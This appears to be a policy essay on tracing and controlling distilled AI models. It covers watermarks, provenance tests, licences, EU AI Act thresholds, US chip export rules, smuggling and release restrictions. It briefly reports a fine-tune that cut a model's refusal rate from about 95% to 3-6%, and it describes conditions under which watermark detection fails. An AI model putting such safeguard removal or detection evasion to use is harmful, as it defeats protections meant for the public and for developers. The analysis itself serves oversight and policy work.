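Investigators often have access only to a model's answers, as with Composer 2. Similar answers are poor evidence that one model descends from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

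One test for descent relies on the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle the data before training, and a model memorizes examples from late in training slightly better than those from early on. Its descendants inherit this pattern. A model trained separately on the same examples should not show it, because its developer would have shuffled them differently.

The original developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each training example and correlates these probabilities with the order in which the examples appeared in training. With *n* examples, chance alone gives correlations of around 1/√*n*. A correlation as small as 0.02 over 100,000 examples is 6.3 times that chance level, and an unrelated model would reach it about once in seven billion tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about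 one in 100 million or lower for all but six.

The developer needs a record of the order of the training data, which it may be the only one to have, and the suspect model's output probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide in full. The developer can estimate these probabilities from the model's ordinary answers, but that takes many more queries.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

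A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would carry one, to comply with the EU's AI Act. When several words would work equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one Claude uses. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it.

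Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain the mathematics of a related watermark. For each possible next word *v*, the key and the preceding words produce a number *R_v* that looks random and lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives that word a probability of *p_v*, it picks the word with the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

Averaged over many keys, every word still appears as often as the model's probabilities require. To test a text of *T* words, the investigator works out the number *R_t* for each word that appears and adds up

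S = −Σ ln(1 − R_t)

In text without the watermark, each word contributes 1 on average, so *S* is about *T*, with a standard deviation of √*T*. Suppose a 1,000-word answer has 200 places where two words were equally likely and 800 where only one word made sense. The 800 forced words contribute 1 each on average, because the watermark had no influence on them. The other 200 contribute 1.5 each on average, because the model always took the word with the higher number. The expected score is 800 + 300 = 1,100. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 1,000 times. With four times as much text and the same mix of words, the odds fall below one in a billion.

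A student model can pick up the watermark's pattern even if its developer doesn't know the key. The watermark always favours the same next word after the same preceding words, so a student trained on enough marked text becomes more likely to produce that word too. Sander and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 2,350 mathematics solutions from a watermarked teacher. They had discarded more than half of the teacher's solutions for wrong answers and other defects, but the watermark was still easy to detect in the student, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. However, their test involved feeding the student the exact solutions it had trained on and recording how it would continue them, which a developer could not normally do if its rival sold only finished answers.

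Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, built a test that needs only the student's answers to new questions. They measure how closely those answers match the teacher's text under the real key, then under many decoy keys that the teacher never used to answer customers. If the student learned nothing from the teacher, the real key is no more likely to match best than any decoy. With *M* decoys,

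p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (M + 1)

so 999 decoys allow a p-value as low as 0.001. At that threshold the test caught 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3%.

Several things weaken the test:

- **Dilution.** With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the student's training examples carried the mark. It caught more than 90% of students once three-quarters did.
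- **Further training.** After more training on unmarked reasoning examples, the test flagged 3% of students at a threshold where chance alone would flag 5%. Reinforcement learning did much less damage.
- **The wrong subject.** At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught every student when it used mathematics problems like those in the training data, but only 5% when it used programming questions and 1% when it used general conversation.

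Anthropic also says its watermark is sparser in code and factual passages, where few words are interchangeable. Most of the campaigns reported by developers targeted coding and reasoning, so the watermark may be sparse in the answers that distillers want.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that student models acquired a detectable pattern in their answers even when they were trained only on a teacher model's scores for those answers. Deliberate efforts to remove the pattern weakened it.

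### Screening thousands of models

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low when testing one suspect model but can cause problems when a developer or regulator screens thousands. Suppose 10,000 models are available for download and 100 of them were trained on a particular teacher model's answers. With Chang and colleagues' detection rates for the one-token watermark, the results would be roughly as follows.

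| False-positive rate | Students caught | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flagged models that are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 | 495 | 84% |
| 1% | 86 | 99 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10 | 11% |

If only 10 models had trained on the teacher's answers, even the strictest threshold would flag about eight of them and 10 unrelated models. To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 1%, the screener would need a threshold of one in a million, and therefore about a million decoy keys. Checking every model against 20 teachers would multiply the number of tests by 20.

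The chance that a positive result is correct therefore depends on why someone ran the test. If traffic records already suggest a one-in-ten chance that a company distilled the teacher, a positive result at the 0.1% threshold raises that chance to about 99%. For a model found in a blind search, where one in 1,000 was distilled from the teacher, the same result raises the chance to only 44%.

### Filtered and reused data

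A positive result may also have an innocent explanation. A company can train on web pages containing Claude's text without opening an account, as DeepSeek says may have happened with OpenAI's answers. Claude's watermark carries no information about the customer, so it cannot show who obtained the text or whether they broke a rule. Accidental copying is a less likely explanation when the signal is strong, since a small share of marked text left no detectable trace in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

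Tracing gets harder when one student model's output becomes the next student's training data. If half of the first student's training examples come from a teacher, and half of the second student's come from the first, only a quarter of the second student's data derives indirectly from the teacher. All of that quarter has passed through a model that learned the watermark imperfectly. Rewriting the text or mixing in output from other teachers dilutes the watermark further.

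Copyright owners have the same difficulty when a model trained on their books generates training data for other models. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof. If a court found that a developer had trained the first model unlawfully, it would presume that models derived principally from that model's output were tainted too. Their developers could rebut the presumption by documenting an independent, lawful origin.

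The guidance on essentially derived plant varieties allows for a similar shift. But a small company that downloaded a dataset in good faith may have no such records, and the presumption would burden it as much as a company that set out to hide its sources.

### Licences that follow the copy

In the 1980s, programmers began trying to set terms for later copies of their work. Richard Stallman's GNU General Public License (GPL), released in 1989, lets anyone copy and change a program. Those who distribute it, changed or not, must pass on the same terms and make the source code available. This arrangement, called copyleft, relies on copyright. Someone who ignores the terms has no permission to copy the program, so its author can sue even without a signed contract.

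In 2004, the Linux programmer Harald Welte took the networking company Sitecom to court in Munich for selling a wireless router that contained his firewall software without offering the source code or the licence terms. The court upheld an injunction that barred Sitecom from distributing the software unless it complied with the software's licence, the GPL.

Copyleft works less well when someone can reproduce what a program does without copying its text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes a dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a program that identifies text encodings. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the result without the old copyleft terms. One analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The original author objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for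 the rewrite to count as independent, but no court has ruled on the dispute. Distillation similarly reproduces what a model does without copying its parameters.

Some model licences also try to cover models trained on the original model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3 required products to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" and prohibited using the model's output to improve other large language models. With Llama 3.1, Meta began to permit such training, but anyone who distributed the resulting model had to put "Llama" at the start of its name. These terms reach further than the standard contract for sharing cells, which leaves the recipient free to use new substances that do not contain the original. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences from Chinese developers require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

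Copyright may not protect a model's parameters, because an automated process produces them. If it does not, these licences are only contracts and may not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

Many people drop the licence terms anyway. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the application's licence removed restrictions in the model's licence. This does not show that anyone used a model in a forbidden way, but a user who reads only the application's licence would not learn of the restrictions. Most models have few restrictions to begin with. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), 61.5% of the models on Hugging Face had ordinary open-source licences, while 12.1% had licences that forbid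 particular uses.

### When a modified model gets a new legal provider

The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a general-purpose model responsible for documenting it, adopting a copyright policy and summarising its training data. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider too only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

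If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a substitute:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, a category the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵
- about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

The Commission's rule is based on how much work the second developer added, whereas plant breeders' rules on derived varieties consider how much of the original remains. This makes the Commission's rule easy to apply without a test of ancestry, provided the company admits which model it started from. A new provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission and take on the Act's safety duties for the modified model.

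According to the guidelines, few modifications are likely to cross the threshold at present, and some of the most dangerous ones will not come close to it. Bot Mutiny's account of the House report describes a test on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. About $4,400 of work cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that sum buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the computing threshold is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission intends to base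 its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

### Proof for a court, a regulator and a buyer

In most civil cases a court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A close match between two models' parameters should be enough to prove by that standard that one descends from the other, particularly if both sides' experts can repeat the test. The developer would still have to prove that the copying broke a licence or infringed a right. A watermark alone is unlikely to prove distillation. A watermark and records of fraudulent accounts together could persuade a judge to order the defendant to hand over its training files, which would be much better evidence than either.

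A regulator can act on weaker evidence, because it can ask for documents before it accuses anyone. The EU's AI Office can request a provider's technical documentation, and a parameter test could reveal that the company had named the wrong base model. False positives do less harm if they lead only to a request for documents, though 99 unnecessary investigations would still be expensive for the companies involved.

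Buyers can set any standard they like, including refusing a product because the seller won't explain where its model came from. The House chairs recommend an AI "bill of materials" that would list such components. This disclosure matters more if governments bar Chinese models from public purchases. A buyer who receives the parameters can check the seller's list against known models in a few minutes, although a model distilled from a banned one would pass this check. Cursor's customers receive only Composer 2's answers, so they would have to trust Anysphere's list or an inspector given access by Anysphere.

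## Controls on chips, model release and market access

Checking a product's components can reveal a banned model, but not a model distilled from one. Controls on the chips that train and run models, the release of the original model, or the sale of finished products could still limit what people do with a copied capability.

### Why chips are easier to control

Someone who buys 1,000 AI chips has at most 1,000 five years later, because making another advanced chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars and that very few companies can run. A government that misses 5% of shipments therefore loses control of 5% of the chips. That loss does not multiply as it did in the soybean example, where one escaped bushel became 778 million in five harvests.

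Chips can, however, train a model whose file anyone can copy. Chip controls limit how much a group can train and run models, but not which models it can possess.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until last month the restrictions did not cover remote use of the chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy, as *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August.

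The United States has both loosened and tightened its rules on chip sales this year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China, the best known being Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers. In May the bureau stated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences (Quartz, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a claim that such subsidiaries had already acquired hundreds of thousands of chips.

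### The November rule on remote access

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public is still commenting on it. It requires a licence in two situations:

1. A company supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States, knowing that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based there count too.
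2. A company ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier files reports.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit equals about 760 H200s.

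Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 H200s for its data centre and rent 1,000 of them to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer. The supplier needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the subsidiary would get 15.8 million units. If the data centre were in Japan and its operator rented the subsidiary only 700 chips, neither requirement would apply. If the operator later increased the rental to 1,000, it would need a licence itself, even if it had bought the chips for other customers.

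Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious only for companies that want to keep buying American chips.

The rule leaves several gaps.

- **Separate data centres.** The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work and data as a single system. A developer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. This would be awkward for a large model's initial training, in which chips constantly exchange results. It would be much easier for reinforcement learning, where separate computers can generate the model's attempts.
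- **Hidden customers.** The first requirement depends on what the supplier knows. The rule demands checks on indirect ownership, but a front company may pass them. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reported the same worry about May's guidance.
- **Recommendation systems.** Chips that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts are exempt from the remote-access requirement. The same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what they are running.
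- **Data centres in the United States.** Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres on American soil and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would go further by extending export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Unlike the November rule, the bill is not yet law.

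### How much computing a follower still needs

Whether these controls can contain distillation depends on what someone wants to build. A cluster of 750 H200s is just within the remote-access limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs about 3 × 10¹⁷. The table uses Alibaba's published figures for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that Alibaba's processors were comparable to H200s. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

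| Task | Computing needed | Time on 750 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling into the Qwen model | 1,800 processor-hours | 2.4 hours |
| Training the same model by reinforcement learning | 17,920 processor-hours | 1 day |
| Repeating DeepSeek-V3's initial training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 4 months |
| A 10²⁶-operation project, if distillation cuts it fivefold | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.1 years |
| The same project without distillation | 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years |

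The fivefold saving is an illustrative figure, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the saving is several-fold but probably not tenfold. Even with that saving, a developer approaching the frontier needs far more computing power than it can rent without a licence under the rule. Distilling into a small model takes an afternoon, so no practical limit on chips would prevent it. The controls are therefore much better suited to slowing a company that wants a general frontier model than to stopping a group that wants one narrow ability.

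Running a model for the public also takes a lot of chips. Suppose a company's model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 100 billion operations, and 10 million people each generate 10,000 tokens a day. That comes to 10²² operations a day. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second while serving users, the company needs about 1,160 chips running day and night. Distillation reduces the number of chips needed only if the student is smaller than the model the company would otherwise have run.

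A private user needs far fewer chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fill the memory of about 20 H200s. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters fits on a good gaming computer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that preventing distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because they also do serious research of their own. Restricting their chips would probably also slow them without stopping them.

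### Smuggling

Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to between 750,000 and a million chips. Their estimate relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many such servers are also ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China.

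The prices reported by Nanos and colleagues are better evidence. Shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the shipments were worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. Some of the AI servers that reached China may have had licences, so this is not a count of smuggled chips, but the prices are hard to explain without a large trade in AI hardware.

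In October, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. At the same price per server, they would hold about 6,000 chips, eight times the limit for remote access.

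Another case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The allegations have not yet been proved in court.

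The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been too slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Few companies handle the chips, but a government with the legal power to stop shipments may have diplomatic reasons not to.

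If the higher estimates are right, smuggling has given Chinese developers enough chips for several very large training runs. But those chips will age, and each replacement has to get past the same controls. The November rule also seems to be affecting sellers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

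### Public sale, selected users or internal use

A developer can also limit copying by limiting who uses its model. Selling to the public brings in the most money but gives distillers the most opportunities. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, distillers get no answers to train on, unless it sells a smaller model distilled from the original.

Access for selected users falls between the two. Having few customers doesn't make answers scarce. If 200 organisations each send 5,000 requests a day, they receive a million answers daily and would match the MiniMax campaign's 13 million exchanges in under two weeks. But a developer can check 200 organisations far more carefully than 24,000 anonymous accounts, and has fewer suspects if answers leak.

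In June 2026 the US government became directly involved in these decisions. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard to judge whether its tests are sensible or fair.

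The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. But anyone who had saved the models' answers before 12 June could still train other models on those answers.

The government has meanwhile dropped a broader control on exporting model parameters. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences for many exports of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Like the standard contract for sharing cells, the control would have loosened as similar material became freely available. The government never enforced it and formally removed it in November's rule.

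The case for withholding a model is that distillers cannot copy its answers without access to them. Delaying general release also gives selected users, such as the maintainers of widely used software, time to use the model to find and fix flaws.

But everyone else, including outside researchers and small companies, cannot use the model in the meantime. The developer, and any government with early access, would gain an advantage that outsiders could not match or examine. Fedasiuk warns that limiting the American industry to models nobody could distil would artificially protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer.

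Keeping a model inside a company also leaves some dangers in place. A thief who takes the parameters gets an exact copy without distillation, much as stealing a hybrid's inbred parent lines let the thief reproduce the hybrid. An employee could misuse the model, or the model could do damage while working on the company's systems. Tests before public release come too late for these risks if the company has already been using the model for months.

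Limiting a model to selected users for a short period is easiest to justify when those users can use it to fix a specific weakness. Withholding a model indefinitely is harder to justify because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. Withholding might lengthen that gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Purchase bans, import exclusion and paid licences

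Governments could instead make copied models less profitable by restricting where companies can sell them. Some proposals have advanced much further than others.

| Measure | Law today | Position for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchase ban | A 2022 law covers certain Chinese chips, and its contracting rules are still proposals | Proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work |
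| Import exclusion | The US can block physical goods that infringe a patent | Analogy only |
| Paid licence to distil | Ordinary contract law allows one | Voluntary, while royalties on grain are only an analogy |

From December 2027, the 2022 law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips made by the Chinese companies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Officials can add other companies with links to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their suppliers, certify that their products contain no banned chips and, if they discover any, report them within 72 hours (DLA Piper, 2026).

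The Republican chairs of two House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, The Record reported in November. A contractor could ask about models much as it could about chips, but the answers would be less reliable, because sellers can rename a model or distil it into a new one. The ban would also do little to punish the original developers. Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use, so those developers would lose influence but hardly any revenue. The better reason for a ban is to keep software that officials distrust out of government systems.

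Import exclusion would also affect private buyers. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act, the US International Trade Commission can block imports that infringe US patents. PolicyRisk's *ITC Slams Door on Rogue Semiconductors* reports that the commission recently did so for semiconductors. The commission found a violation of two of the patent's claims and held four others invalid, so the patent's owner still had to prove its case in detail.

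The same procedure would not work for a model that someone downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that the commission's power covers material things, not digital files sent over the internet. Congress would have to change the law, and an AI developer would still need a patent that the student model infringed. Monsanto got Dutch customs to detain cargoes of soy meal but lost in court because its patent did not cover the meal. A ban on downloads would also be harder to enforce, since a model file can cross a border without passing through customs.

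Paid licences would give followers a lawful alternative. In 2024 OpenAI began to let customers distil its large models into its smaller ones. The smaller models stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could charge for every answer and withdraw access. A broader licence could let a customer train and keep its own model in return for a fee, safety tests and a promise not to publish the parameters.

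Such a licence might make bans on fraudulent accounts easier to enforce, because honest companies would no longer have to choose between breaking the terms and going without. India's experience with unapproved cotton suggests that having a legal option matters. The price would have to be low, as Brazil's 1% royalty was, or buyers would go back to intermediaries. Collecting a share of revenue would work only while the student model earned money through a known company. Once someone published its parameters, no one could collect royalties from thousands of private users the way grain buyers collected them from farmers.

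Licences would therefore suit developers that mainly want to be paid. A developer could leave dangerous subjects out of the licensed answers, but a customer could still break the licence and release the model. The US government would also be unlikely to let American developers license their best models to the Chinese companies it accuses of distilling them.

### Capability from outside the model

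All these controls treat a model as the main source of a capability. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways people can also make an existing model more capable without training a better one.

A model can use more computing per question to get better results, either by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times. If it finds a working solution in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Repeated attempts work well for tasks where success is obvious, such as breaking into a test computer, but less well where the user can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that enabled a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

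A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and checks the results. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Once someone publishes a successful scaffold, others can copy it at almost no cost.

**Restricted assets.** A government might connect a model to classified data or specialised equipment that the model's developer never had. The developer cannot test for the resulting abilities in advance. But only a few organisations hold such assets, so this route spreads capabilities less widely.

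A test before release can therefore underestimate what a model will later do. This also weakens the case for relying on a lead over open-weight models, because someone with an older model can make up some of the difference with more computing and a good scaffold. Chip controls limit how much computing large operations can add, but a small group working on one problem can run a few chips for longer.

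One objection is that a weak model stays weak whatever people build around it. Many of the best-known scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to add to controls on models, not replace them. They argue that as freely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best performance still requires a frontier model. This seems right. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators paid less attention to model developers, but that does not make the argument wrong.

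They suggest giving some responsibility to companies that build products around models and to cloud providers. A cloud provider could check its customers' identities and look for unusual computing patterns, such as those produced by scanning large amounts of code for flaws. The November rule already requires overseas data centres to check who their customers are, though for a different purpose. Reading what customers run would raise serious privacy problems, and misuse might not stand out from ordinary heavy use. None of these measures would find someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

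Goemans and colleagues also argue for preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway. In biology, this can mean controlling the materials a dangerous project needs. US policy directs federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, which makes it harder to turn a model's instructions into a pathogen. In computing, it means fixing software flaws and making essential services faster to restore after an attack.

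Preparation works against both copied and independently developed capabilities, and it doesn't require tracing a model's ancestry. However, it is slow, and some harms are difficult to defend against. Delaying a model's release can allow more time to prepare. For example, if a capability would normally spread in four months and hospitals need six to repair the software it threatens, withholding the model for three months gives them enough time, provided they start immediately.
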